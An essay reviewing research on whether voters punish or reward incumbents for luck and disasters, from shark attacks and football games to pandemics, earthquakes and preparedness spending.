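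Other studies of weather reach similar results and suggest that the effect works through people's incomes. Andrew Healy, in a working paper quoted in *Political Scapegoating*, found that a moderate drought lost the president's party about 1.3 per cent of the vote in farm states and had no significant effect elsewhere. Farming supports far more voters in India, and the effect there seems to be larger. *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior*, an article on floods in Croatia, reports an Indian estimate that governing coalitions lose 3.25 points when rainfall is one standard deviation away from the ideal amount. Rainfall that far from the ideal is fairly common, so Indian governments would often lose votes because of it.

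Later work has only partly supported the American result. Graham, Huber, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior*, gathered the data again from scratch and added more recent elections. The effect of droughts and floods held up with the new elections included, but not when they compared each place with its own usual voting record instead of with other places. A region with extreme weather may also tend to turn against incumbents for some other reason, and the original method could fail to separate that tendency from the effect of the weather. The same team re-examined a study of tornadoes and found that its main result depended on coding one variable differently from how the article described it.

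Achen and Bartels also looked for signs that voters punished incumbents after plagues of locusts and the influenza pandemic of 1918, and found none. They concluded that voters punish politicians for their suffering only when somebody persuades them that politicians are to blame, which also fits their account of the shark attacks. Fowler and Hall objected that Achen and Bartels had criticised voters both for reacting to sharks and drought and for failing to react to influenza, for which a rational electorate might well have held its leaders to account. If either response counts against voters, no result could have counted in their favour. The theory of blame would be easier to test if researchers recorded who was blaming whom before they looked at the votes.

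Oil prices are a cleaner measure of economic luck. World markets set them, and the governor of Louisiana or Oklahoma can do almost nothing about them, yet they strongly affect employment in those states. In *Are Voters Rational?* (2002), the economist Justin Wolfers found that voters in oil-producing states tend to re-elect their governors when the price rises and remove them when it falls. Voters in states whose economies swing more sharply than the nation's over the business cycle made a similar mistake, keeping governors in national booms and dismissing them in national recessions. Wolfers described such voters as quasi-rational because they respond to results but attribute too many of them to the governor.

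Ebeid and Rodden (2006) judged the same voters more favourably. They found that a governor's electoral fortunes follow the state economy closely in most of the country but hardly at all in states that depend on farming and natural resources, as if voters there knew that governors can't control the weather or world prices. The two studies are hard to reconcile, and both share a problem with the Jersey Shore case. The economies of the oil states rise and fall together, so a dozen elections in the year of a price collapse may provide little more evidence than one.

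### College football

Unlike a drought or an oil slump, a lost football game doesn't leave voters poorer, and the result is close to random once one allows for which team was expected to win. In *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance* (2010), Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo compared elections for president, governor and senator in places where the local college team had won or lost in the previous ten days. They found that a win raised the incumbent party's vote share by about 1.6 percentage points. In some of the tests they used betting odds to separate surprising wins from expected ones. A survey during the 2009 college basketball tournament supported the result, with surprising wins raising people's approval of President Obama.

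Their explanation was that people in a good mood, whatever the cause, judge whoever is in charge more kindly without noticing why. In the basketball survey, the effect shrank when the interviewers first drew people's attention to how their team had done.

In *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes explain why they suspected the result even though they thought the design was sound. They had seen little reason beforehand to expect an effect, the test was too weak to detect a small one reliably, and journals would probably have ignored a finding that football does not matter. Since they could not rerun fifty years of football and elections, in 2015 they worked out what else should be true if the effect were real. It should be stronger in the team's home county, in places where people care more about college football,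 and when the incumbent is personally on the ballot. Professional games should have a similar effect. None of these predictions held.

Healy, Malhotra and Mo replied that a handful of extra tests should not outweigh the rest of the evidence, including the survey. In *Reply to Healy et al*, Fowler and Montagnes (2015) defended the value of independent tests and predictions made in advance. The extra tests do not rule out every version of the mood theory, since it might allow for a bad mood that spreads evenly across a state. But each qualification makes the theory less like the one that first seemed to explain the result.

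Graham and colleagues then tried to settle the matter with a procedure both sides might accept. As they explain in *A call for an open science approach to improve the transparency of observational research*, their team included people with and without a stake in the original findings. They published their planned analyses in advance, partly to stop anyone from searching for a version in which the effect vanished. They acknowledged that risk, saying they could have debunked any of the three studies they examined if they had set out to. After they added recent elections, the football estimates became weaker but mostly kept the expected sign, and they judged the evidence broadly supportive.

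The disagreement that followed is about what counts as replicating a finding about the past. Suppose that a study of 1,000 cases shows an effect of 2 points purely by luck, and that 400 new cases show none. The average over all 1,400 is still 1.4 points. A pooled estimate will therefore tend to keep the original sign even if the original finding was a fluke, and Fowler and Montagnes argue that only the new cases can show whether it was. In elections after 2006 alone, they found that most of the estimates had the opposite sign from the original finding, and they could rule out an effect as large as the one first reported.

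Graham and colleagues replied in *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies* that elections from 1980 to 1984 should also count as new data, because the 2010 study had no betting odds for those years. With those years included, the new data strengthen the case for an effect, though Graham and colleagues accept that the original study overstated it. Fowler and Montagnes pointed out that the plan published in advance had listed those years as part of the old sample. They also argued that the original study had already used those elections, so any luck in them would carry over with or without an adjustment for the odds. Their argument is stronger on this point, because adding a control to old data can improve an estimate but can't supply fresh evidence that the first result was not a fluke.

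Gelman takes a position between the two in *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes* (2022). He doubts that the effect is exactly zero, but expects it to be small and to vary so much from place to place that an average would barely show it. He also distrusts large effects from trivial causes in general, because if football games, shark attacks and a hundred other things each moved many votes, they would constantly mask one another and no researcher could pick out any one of them. Fowler accepted the correction, agreeing that football probably has some effect, though a negligible one.

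Evidence from outside the United States also favours the sceptics. Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, matched sports results with candidates' votes in Irish general elections from 1922 to 2020 and local elections from 1942 to 2019. They state their finding in the title of their summary for The Loop, *Sport and politics do mix, but match results don't swing elections*. They suggest that Irish voters may not need to rely on their mood because they often meet their politicians and know a good deal about politics. They may be right, but we would also expect this result if match results had never moved votes anywhere.

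### A lottery in the laboratory

Election returns can't show whether people are able to ignore luck, because too much else happens before an election. In *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision-Making* (2012), Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz tested this with a game that left out the rest of politics. An "allocator", standing in for a politician, paid each player a different sum each round. Some allocators paid more on average than others, and the sums also varied by chance. Partway through, players chose whether to keep their allocator or take a new one for the remaining rounds, so they only had to judge whether their allocator's average was good enough. They earned real money, and the instructions told them that every past round was equally informative.

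In one experiment, some players received the result of an unrelated lottery during the game. The lottery changed how much money they had, but they knew it had nothing to do with their allocator. Players who did well in the lottery were still more inclined to keep their allocator. This is almost pure blind retrospection, since the game had no newspapers or party machines that could otherwise explain the result.

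The other two experiments concerned timing. Players who learned of the choice only shortly before making it gave more weight to recent payments than players who had known from the start. A campaign-style message that drew attention to recent payments had a similar effect. These results support Healy and Lenz's finding that judgements of the economy are biased towards the election year, and suggest that politicians can increase this bias by talking about the last few months.

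The experiments show that the biases exist even when people have good reason to avoid them. They can't show how many votes the biases change in a real election, where a voter has party loyalties, hears from an opposition and has more at stake than a small payment. Some of these influences might correct the biases, but an opposition might also campaign against the government by blaming it for bad luck.

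### How large the biases are

The table sets each original finding beside what later work did to it. The field estimates are in percentage points of the vote.

| Source of luck | Original finding | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shark attacks, 1916 | Wilson lost about 3 points in beach counties | Swings this large are common without sharks; 97 attacks give a loss of 0.5, indistinguishable from zero |
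| Droughts and wet spells | Incumbents usually lose votes; about 1.3 points in US farm states in Healy's estimate | The general effect survives added elections but not comparison of each place with itself |
| Oil prices | Governors of oil states gain when prices rise and lose when they fall | Ebeid and Rodden find little economic voting in resource and farm states |
| College football | A win adds about 1.6 points | Probably much smaller; both sides agree that the first estimate was too high |
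| Unrelated lottery | Lucky players more often keep their allocator | Experimental; no direct measure in votes |
| Timing of results | Recent results count for too much | Experimental, and consistent with US presidential elections |

The two biases with experimental support are people's tendencies to give too much weight to recent results and to let unrelated good or bad luck affect their view of an incumbent. Field estimates of the second effect rarely exceed 3 points, even at face value. The true average is probably lower, because studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. A shift of 1 or 2 points changes the winner only when an election is already close. If one election in five were that close, and chance events tipped half of those, such luck would decide one election in ten. The mayor in the earlier example keeps working as long as luck decides fewer than one election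 in three.

Economic luck is a more serious problem than shark attacks or football results, because the economy affects nearly everyone and voters respond to it strongly, even though its performance in any single year may depend little on the government. Voters who dismiss a government for a recession it did not cause are making, on a national scale, the error that Wolfers attributed to voters in oil states. Achen and Bartels found signs of this error in the Great Depression, when voters seem to have rewarded and punished incumbents for the economy's ups and downs whatever policies they favoured.

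## Reading a disaster as evidence about a ruler

Ashworth and colleagues argue that sensible voters need not ignore an event no ruler could have caused. No mayor can cause a hurricane, but the damage it does depends partly on whether the mayor kept the drains clear, the sea wall sound and the emergency services ready. A storm can therefore reveal something about a mayor that voters couldn't have learned in good weather. Research on blind retrospection mostly assumes instead that sensible voters would ignore such events, which would make every vote an incumbent loses because of a drought a mistake.

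### What a hurricane reveals

Suppose good mayors prepare their towns for storms and bad ones don't, and voters can't observe the preparations directly. From what they know, voters give the sitting mayor a two-thirds chance of being good and an untried challenger a one-half chance. In a term without a hurricane they learn nothing more, so they keep the mayor, who is more likely to be good. If a hurricane strikes, they see how the town copes and learn for certain which kind of mayor they have. They keep a good one and replace a bad one with the challenger.

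If hurricanes struck half of 600 such towns, every mayor in the 300 calm towns would win. In the 300 stricken towns, the 200 good mayors would win and the 100 bad ones would lose. Hurricanes would therefore cut the re-election rate from 100 to 67 per cent, even though voters had made no mistake. A researcher comparing the two groups might wrongly conclude that voters had blamed mayors for the weather. The storms would also leave the stricken towns better governed. After the election, 250 of them would have a good mayor, made up of the 200 who were re-elected and 50 of the 100 challengers, compared with 200 of the calm towns.

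On average, the hurricanes do not lower voters' opinion of their mayors. Voters become certain that their mayor is good in two-thirds of the stricken towns and bad in the other third, so the average chance of a mayor being good, in voters' eyes, is still two-thirds. Some mayors lose anyway, because all of them would have won without a hurricane and a better opinion can't win them more elections. Hurricanes help unpopular mayors. If voters thought the sitting mayor had only a one-third chance of being good, the mayor would lose every election in calm weather and win one in three after a hurricane.

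Real storms reveal less than this. Suppose the taps keep running after a hurricane in 80 per cent of towns with good mayors and 40 per cent of towns with bad ones. When the taps fail, the probability that the mayor is good drops from 67 to 40 per cent, and voters still choose the challenger. Mayors again win two elections in three. But some of the losers are now good mayors who had bad luck, and only 70 per cent of the towns hit have a good mayor after the election, compared with 83 per cent when the storm revealed every mayor's quality. How many incumbents lose is therefore a poor measure of how much voters have learned.

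### When a shock should leave votes unchanged

The conventional view follows from a standard model in which a disaster takes the same amount away from results under every ruler. Ashworth and colleagues show how much depends on this detail. They write the result that voters see as

(quality of the ruler − size of the disaster)^k + luck,

where the exponent k determines whether a disaster makes the difference between good and bad rulers larger or smaller.

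Let a good ruler's quality be 25 and a bad ruler's 16. If k = 1, they produce results of 25 and 16 in a normal term, apart from luck. A disaster of size 16 reduces these to 9 and 0. The gap is 9 with or without the disaster, so voters can lower their standard by 16 and judge as they would have otherwise. The incumbent's chance of re-election does not change. If disasters do change how people vote in this case, voters are making a mistake.

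If k = ½, the normal results are 5 and 4, and the disaster reduces them to 3 and 0. The gap grows from 1 to 3 while luck varies as much as before, so the result is stronger evidence about the ruler, as in the hurricane case. If k = 2, the disaster shrinks the gap from 369 (625 − 256) to 81 (81 − 0), so the result is weaker evidence. Ashworth and colleagues give the example of a disaster that stops all investment and so hides a ruler's talent for attracting it.

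A disaster leaves voters with the same amount of information as before only when k = 1. For any other value, it should change the incumbent's chances, unless voters happen to think both candidates are exactly as likely to be good as bad. Ashworth and colleagues see no reason to expect k to be exactly 1, and note that researchers adopted the additive model because it was easy to work with. Voters might even demand a better result after a disaster than in a normal term, because poor performance in a revealing crisis counts more heavily against an incumbent they had trusted.

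This argument shows that lost votes are compatible with rational voting, but not that voters are rational. Depending on k and on what they believed beforehand, rational voters might punish an incumbent after a disaster, reward one or do neither. To test whether voters are rational, a researcher has to find out how the disaster affected what they could learn and which candidate they preferred before it. College football is an easier case because voters learn nothing about government from a game, so any effect on their votes would be a mistake.

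If the learning argument is right, disasters that reveal something about incumbents should help them most where they are unpopular, because voters who already mean to vote against an incumbent can change their minds only in the incumbent's favour. *Natural Disasters, 'Partisan Retrospection,' and U.S. Presidential Elections* (2022) examines elections from 1972 to 2004 and reports almost the opposite. The president's party did no worse after disasters in counties that favoured it, but lost ground in counties that were safe for its opponents. This looks more like partisans finding another reason to blame a president they disliked than like learning. The test isn't decisive, because even safe counties have some undecided voters, but it is evidence against the learning argument.

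### Tornadoes, monsoons and floods

If voters treat damage as evidence about a ruler, they should punish rulers only for losses that a better government could have reduced. Healy and Malhotra (2010), in *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting*, looked for this pattern in how tornadoes affected US presidential elections. They found that the president's party lost votes over economic damage but not over deaths, which they thought governments could do little to prevent. The party lost votes only where no disaster declaration, which makes federal aid available, followed the tornado. They concluded that voters were judging how the government handled the disaster.

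Blind voters could produce much the same pattern. A disaster declaration brings money, and people whose roofs the government helped replace have less to be angry about, whether or not they have thought about who was responsible. The contrast with deaths is also weaker evidence than it looks, because government policy on sirens, shelters and building rules affects how many people die. Graham and colleagues also found that the study's main result depends on how it coded one variable, which is another reason for caution.

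Better evidence comes from cases where two politicians share responsibility for relief. When an American governor asks for federal disaster aid and the president refuses, the president loses votes and the governor gains them. Uncompensated losses alone can't explain this, because they should make voters equally angry with both. Abad and Maurer (2021) note in *Do Pandemics Shape Elections?* that a later study has challenged the research behind this finding.

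India offers a larger test, since harvests depend on the monsoon and much of the electorate lives by farming. Jagdish Shettigar, of the Bharatiya Janata Party, said that parties lose elections for mishandling a bad monsoon, not for the monsoon itself. He blamed his party's 1998 defeat in Delhi on its handling of an onion shortage, not on the drought that caused it. Cole, Healy and Werker (2012), in *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?*, tested this claim on more than 21,000 contests in state elections over almost 25 years.

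Shettigar was partly right. Ruling coalitions lost the roughly 3 points mentioned earlier for each standard deviation of bad rainfall, and less if they spent more on relief. But an average increase in relief won back only about a seventh of the loss. Incumbents outside the ruling coalition had no significant loss, which suggests that voters blamed the people who controlled the relief budget. Other research on Indian state elections found instead that voters punished only legislators outside the government, who had less access to relief money.

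Cole and colleagues describe a second way in which sensible voters might punish a government for the weather, one that works even when k = 1. Suppose a farmer's income is the sum of the government's ability, the weather and luck, and each of these varies over an equally wide range. A farmer who knows only that income is 30 units below normal should attribute a third of the shortfall to each cause, and so lower their estimate of the government's ability by 10. Farmers can see that it hasn't rained, but they may not know how much of the crop a better-run irrigation system would have saved. As long as they are unsure, they will partly blame the government for the weather.

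The link between rain and votes can't show which account is right, because voters who wrongly believed that the weather had no effect on their income would also punish governments for bad monsoons. The timing of relief is more informative. Cole and colleagues found that voters rewarded relief only if it came in the season before the election. They didn't reward relief after a failed monsoon two years earlier, though it should reveal about as much about a government's ability. State governments gave more relief in election years, so they seem to have noticed this pattern.

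The Elbe flood of August 2002 came at a better time for the German government, shortly before the federal election on 22 September. The government, led by the Social Democrats (SPD), responded with a large and rapid aid programme. A comparison of areas inside and outside the flood zone suggests that this raised the SPD's vote share by 7 percentage points in the affected areas. About a quarter of the gain lasted until the 2005 election, and none of it until 2009. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Elections after the flood*, conservative voters in particular moved to the SPD, and the extra votes probably secured its victory.

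The flood may have shown voters that the government was capable, as a hurricane does in the model. But Germans everywhere could learn this by watching the response on television, while only people in the flooded areas received aid. Comparing flooded areas with the rest of the country leaves out whatever everyone learned and mainly measures the effects of living in the flood zone. The 7 points therefore look more like gratitude for help, or the effect of seeing it arrive, than a general conclusion about the government's competence. They disappeared within seven years, which fits this reading, though later events might also have changed people's minds.

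### Voting after mass death

Floods and tornadoes usually kill few people, but the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 617,000 in the United States, or 0.6 per cent of the population. Its deadliest wave was still under way when the country voted that November. Voters had good reason to judge their governments on the pandemic. Health boards in most states could close businesses and ban gatherings, but only some used these powers. The mayor of Newark let bars sell alcohol through the side door during a state-ordered closure, then announced that the order no longer applied to the city. President Wilson made no public statement about the disease.

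Achen and Bartels found no sign that voters responded, but they had figures for only 16 states and 29 cities. Abad and Maurer compared 951 counties with more and fewer excess deaths (deaths above the normal number), allowing for earlier votes, wages and war casualties. Where excess mortality was twice as high, incumbents lost between 0.6 and 1.0 points more in the elections for Congress and for governor. Deaths might have been higher in places that were turning against incumbents for other reasons, so they also used only the variation they could predict from mortality in 1917 and the distance to army camps, where the disease spread early. The effect remained, but it was gone by the 1920 elections.

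In an average county, doubling excess mortality meant almost four more deaths for every 1,000 people, so a point or less is a very mild punishment. Abad and Maurer also could not tell whether voters were punishing poor decisions or reacting to the deaths themselves. Comparing counties may understate the response. If voters nationwide blamed the federal government for the national death toll, every county would have swung in the same direction, and that shift would not have shown up in the comparison. The national vote moved 4.1 points towards the Republicans that year, but the war and government control of farm prices were also issues, and nobody can say how much of the swing was due to influenza.

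German voters responded differently to the same pandemic. Bauernschuster, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Effects of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Weimar Germany*, followed 362 constituencies through 14 elections between 1893 and 1933. Voting in constituencies with high and low influenza mortality had followed similar trends until 1912, the last election before the pandemic. From January 1919 the harder-hit constituencies shifted to the left. Those at the 75th percentile of influenza mortality gave left-wing parties 2.1 percentage points more of the vote than those at the 25th, and the difference lasted until 1933. Influenza deaths were unrelated to how incumbents fared.

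The voters had few incumbents to punish. The emperor, not parliament, had appointed the wartime chancellors, and the old government had already fallen. Censorship had also kept people from learning much about how officials had handled the disease. Bauernschuster and colleagues argue that the pandemic instead persuaded people that health was the state's responsibility, and so helped the parties with a record on health. When they divided the broad political camps into smaller groups, they found that only the socialists and liberals gained. The Social Democrats had helped to run local health insurance, and the National Liberals had supported the movement for public hygiene.

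If this is right, voters can learn from a disaster without learning anything about the ruler. An epidemic can convince people that they have neglected a danger, and they can then choose whoever seems most likely to deal with it, without judging the last government. The evidence isn't entirely consistent. In an earlier study, Blickle found that cities in the harder-hit regions later gave more votes to the Nazis, but that study used 25 large regions, and the finer data show no shift towards extreme parties.

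In a careful analysis of the 2020 US presidential election, Baccini and colleagues found that Donald Trump lost more votes where there were more Covid-19 cases, especially in states that had issued no stay-at-home order. The pandemic had at first seemed to have remarkably little effect on the election, but Abad and Maurer point out that this impression came from simple plots of deaths against votes in a limited number of places. This account comes from an earlier version of *The Political Effects of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Weimar Germany* (Bauernschuster, Blum and colleagues, 2023). The difference between states suggests that some voters were judging policy as well as reacting to the disease. But Republicans and Democrats disagreed about how dangerous the virus was and followed the rules to different degrees, so the number of cases in a place partly reflected how its people already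 voted.

### Three answers from one earthquake

The earthquakes that struck southern Turkey on 6 February 2023 killed about 54,000 people and caused more than $100 billion in losses. National elections followed on 14 May. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party, the AKP, had governed for two decades, long enough to be responsible for how strictly officials enforced building rules. Voters therefore had unusually good reason to treat the disaster as evidence about his rule.

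The AKP had benefited from an earlier disaster. An earthquake in 1999 killed more than 17,000 people, many of them in unsafe blocks that corruption had allowed builders to put up. According to Chatham House's *The earthquake might upend more than Turkey’s elections* (2023), voters punished the governing coalition for the corruption and a chaotic rescue effort when they removed it in 2002. Turkey also had a severe banking crisis in 2001, which would have endangered any government, so it is hard to tell how much the earthquake contributed to the defeat.

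Researchers disagree about how the 2023 earthquake affected the vote in Turkey. Demirdöğen and Olhan (2025), in *Fifty-four thousand deaths, zero electoral impact*, found no significant change in the AKP's vote or in turnout, even after allowing for the many people who had moved away. Saglamdemir (2025), in *Crisis, Media and Consent*, used satellite images to count collapsed buildings in each district and found that Erdoğan gained 7 points in the worst-hit districts, a gain that had vanished by the local elections of March 2024. Bogatyrev, in *Shifting Ground*, examined 45,000 localities and found that the AKP lost about 2.5 points in the affected regions.

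Each study has to estimate how these places would have voted without an earthquake. That is difficult because the damage fell on one connected part of the country, so any other reason for that region to swing in 2023 would look like an effect of the earthquake. The New Jersey beach counties had the same problem. Bogatyrev's method reduces it by giving more weight to unaffected localities whose earlier votes had moved in a similar way. He also published his hypotheses in advance, which left him less freedom to choose a convenient comparison. His estimate, a loss of 2.5 points, is probably the best of the three, and it is small for a disaster on this scale.

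Surveys help explain why the punishment was so light. Saglamdemir reports that most people, whatever their politics, thought the government had been unprepared, but that Erdoğan's supporters blamed the construction industry. More than 90 per cent of Turkish media outlets have ties to the government. In pro-government coverage of the earthquake, 29 per cent of the content was about national unity and 28 per cent blamed builders. Deliveries of food, tents and containers to each district did not account for the voting pattern. Demirdöğen and Olhan also think that strong party loyalties shaped how people saw the response, and that gains in some regions offset losses in others.

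In the hurricane example, voters who see a flooded town know at once that the mayor failed to prepare it. People in Turkey could also see the collapsed buildings, but to learn anything about their president from them, they had to know who was supposed to inspect buildings and whether a different government would have done it better. They got much of that information from media the president could influence.

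### Disasters just before an election

Responsibility should be clearer in local government, since residents usually know who their mayor is. In *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, Taheri Hosseinkhani (2025) studied 10,918 candidacies in US mayoral elections between 1989 and 2021, comparing each city with itself over time and allowing for national trends. Disasters in the year before an election had no effect on the incumbent's vote on average, but those in the last three months raised it by about 6 points and improved the chance of victory by as much as 11 points. As a check, the study also looked at elections held before the disasters, and the disasters did not appear to affect them.

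Voters learning about their mayor's ability is a poor explanation for this result. A flood six months before an election shows voters as much about a mayor as one six weeks before it, and if voters were learning from disasters, bad mayors should lose as much support as good mayors gain. Taheri Hosseinkhani attributes the boost to voters' short memories and to the attention a mayor gets while managing a crisis. It may be another example of the bias towards recent events that appeared in judgements of the economy and in the laboratory.

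The 6-point figure is somewhat doubtful because the disaster records identify only the state, so a flood in one corner of Texas counts as a disaster for every Texan city that votes soon afterwards. Taheri Hosseinkhani argues that such errors usually make estimates too small. But if a typical disaster directly affected one city in five and voters in the other four did not react, mayors in the affected cities would have to gain about 30 points to produce an average of 6, which is hard to believe. Either people also rally round their mayor when a disaster strikes elsewhere in the state, or the estimate is too high.

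Turnout also fell, by 1.4 points on average after a disaster in the year before the election and by 2 points after one in the last three months. People who have lost their homes may have moved away or have more urgent things to do than vote, and they are also the most likely to have seen the mayor's preparations fail. So some of the incumbents' gain may come from critics not voting. The same thing may have happened in Turkey, where Bogatyrev found that turnout rose in moderately damaged places and fell in the worst-hit ones.

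### Does punishment grow with the disaster?

There is little evidence that larger disasters lose rulers more votes, as they should if elections are to make rulers careful about catastrophes.

| Disaster | Scale | Effect on incumbents' vote |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza in the United States, 1918 | About 617,000 deaths | Loss of 0.6 to 1.0 points where excess mortality was twice as high |
| Influenza in Germany, 1918 | About 0.5 per cent of the population died | None found; 2.1 points more for the left in harder-hit places |
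| Earthquakes in Turkey, 2023 | About 54,000 deaths | Estimates from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 7 |
| Poor monsoons in India | Rainfall one standard deviation from the ideal | Loss of just over 3 points |
| Elbe flood, 2002 | Regional flood with a large aid programme | Gain of 7 points |
| Disasters before US mayoral elections | At least 10 deaths, 100 people affected or a declared emergency | None on average; gain of about 6 points in the last three months |

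Indian governments seem to have lost more votes after a poor monsoon than American incumbents lost in 1918 from a doubling of excess influenza deaths. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different countries and methods. Within a single kind of disaster, punishment seems to grow with severity. Voters punished incumbents more in American counties with more influenza deaths, and Indian voters reacted more strongly the further the rain was from its ideal level. But the American increase was slight, and Abad and Maurer conclude that nobody should have expected the much milder pandemic of 2020 to decide an election.

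Voters can be right to punish a ruler only lightly for an enormous disaster. Suppose a moderate flood breaks through the sea wall in 10 per cent of well-run towns and 80 per cent of badly run ones. A breach is eight times as probable under a bad mayor, so if the mayor had a two-thirds chance of being good beforehand, the breach lowers it to 20 per cent. An extreme flood might break through in 95 per cent of well-run towns and in all badly run ones. It does far more damage, but a breach lowers the chance that the mayor is good only to about 66 per cent. Voters who want the best mayor should therefore dismiss this one after the moderate flood but not after the extreme one.

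That excuse works only when better government would have made little difference. It doesn't apply to Turkey, where stricter inspection would have left fewer unsafe buildings to collapse. It applies only partly to the 1918 pandemic, because local governments had some ways to slow the disease and used them very unevenly.

Even if voters traced every death to the right official, they could punish that official only so severely. In the earlier model, a mayor works only if the better chance of re-election is worth the effort, and office is worth the same to the mayor whether neglect would leave the town without water for four days or drown a thousand people. Suppose office is worth 10 to the mayor, and maintaining the sea wall would raise the chance of re-election by 0.3 but take effort equivalent to a loss of 4. The mayor would gain 3 and lose 4 by doing the work, so the mayor neglects the wall,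 however many people live behind it.

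## Giving credit for disasters prevented

Suppose a more conscientious mayor repairs the sea wall, and the streets stay dry in a storm the following winter. Residents have experienced months of roadworks, a higher tax bill and what seemed an ordinary wet night. To give the mayor proper credit, they need to know the counterfactual, which is how high the water would have risen in their homes if the mayor had left the wall alone. They can't observe this directly. If no storm comes before the election, they have even less evidence to judge by.

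Relief, or spending to help victims after a disaster, is much easier to credit than prevention. A family that receives $5,000 for a ruined roof knows it would be $5,000 worse off without the money. An ambitious mayor might therefore do better by letting the flood wall decay and paying out generously after the flood, even if every household would have preferred the repairs.

### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

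In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra looked for this pattern in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They added up federal spending in more than 3,000 counties over the three years before each election. They counted payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris as relief, and flood control, erosion works and emergency planning as preparedness. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings.

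Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the president's party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly below zero and well within the range of chance.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in disaster damage. By their estimate, spending 1 per cent more over two presidential terms (about $6.7 million) reduced damage in the next term by 0.105 per cent (about $49 million). That is a little over $7 saved per dollar in a single term. The $15 figure also counts later terms, and allows for interest and for the works wearing out.

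Given that figure's margin of error, a dollar might have saved anything from about $1.60 to $13 in one term. The figure is also an average, so the next dollar would save less if agencies had already done the most urgent projects. But even a saving of $1.60 per dollar would justify spending more. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives $4 to $15 as the range of expert estimates.

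Federal spending moved away from preparedness. The government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election, and 5 cents before the 2004 election. Without the grants made to fire departments after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the 2004 figure would have been 1 cent. Relief spending meanwhile rose from $5 to $68 per person. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that the change was partly a response to critics, who had focused on the government's failures to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

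Mayors, like presidents, seem to gain no votes from prevention. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French municipalities whose mayors sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Disasters reduced the mayors' chances of winning. Prevention plans reduced the harm to municipal budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for having them. Voters did reward mayors for investing and for reducing debt, so a prevention plan might still help a mayor indirectly by keeping the town out of debt after a flood.

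### Why voters might ignore preparedness

The missing counterfactual is only one possible explanation, but Healy and Malhotra's results count against three others. Projects that began and ended within one term won no votes either, which suggests the problem isn't that voters lose track of who paid for a levee built over three presidencies. Voters also don't seem to reward only recent spending, since money spent in the last year before the election had about the same effect as money spent over three years. Larger projects, which people are more likely to notice, did no better than small ones.

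Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief spent on shared work such as clearing debris did not. This is hard to explain if voters simply can't work out what would have happened without the spending. Anyone can see that the debris has gone and picture the street with it still there, yet voters gave the president no credit. Votes for relief seem to be largely thanks for money received, like some of the votes that German flood victims gave the Social Democrats in 2002. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether a household would be equally grateful for a grant to strengthen its roof.

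A disaster can make people want preparedness for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, which explains part of the fall but hardly all of it. Something similar had happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, when the federal government began to improve the levees. It planned to finish in 1978 but still hadn't finished when Katrina struck.

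One programme may have kept people's attention without a disaster. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and worked directly with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in their counties than the change elsewhere would predict. FEMA did not choose the communities at random, so other differences between the places might explain the gain. The Bush administration still cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area. The programme's supporters say it limited the damage there.

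### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object that election returns can't show this, because people who want prevention can't reward a president for spending they have never heard of. They instead surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

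People sometimes invent opinions to satisfy an interviewer, so Gilens and colleagues checked how solid these opinions were. Before mentioning prevention, they asked people what came to mind about spending on disasters. Thirty per cent brought up prevention and 33 per cent relief. Later they presented nine reasons to favour prevention and ten to favour relief. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the reasons for it, and 0.72 among those who had also read the reasons for relief. Support for putting relief first fell by a similar amount, from 0.61 to 0.55.

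They also ran an experiment in which each person rated four versions of a governor seeking re-election: one who had increased spending on prevention, one who had not, and the same pair for relief. The governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It also raised the share of people who would "definitely vote for" the governor by 9.9 points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

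This is the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found in real elections, so it matters whether people act on such answers. Gilens and colleagues found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with disaster preparedness. State legislatures had put 11 of them to voters at general elections, and voters approved nine of those (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of all such measures over a similar period. One more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73 per cent, so the comparison shows only that prevention is about as popular as the other things legislatures ask voters to approve.

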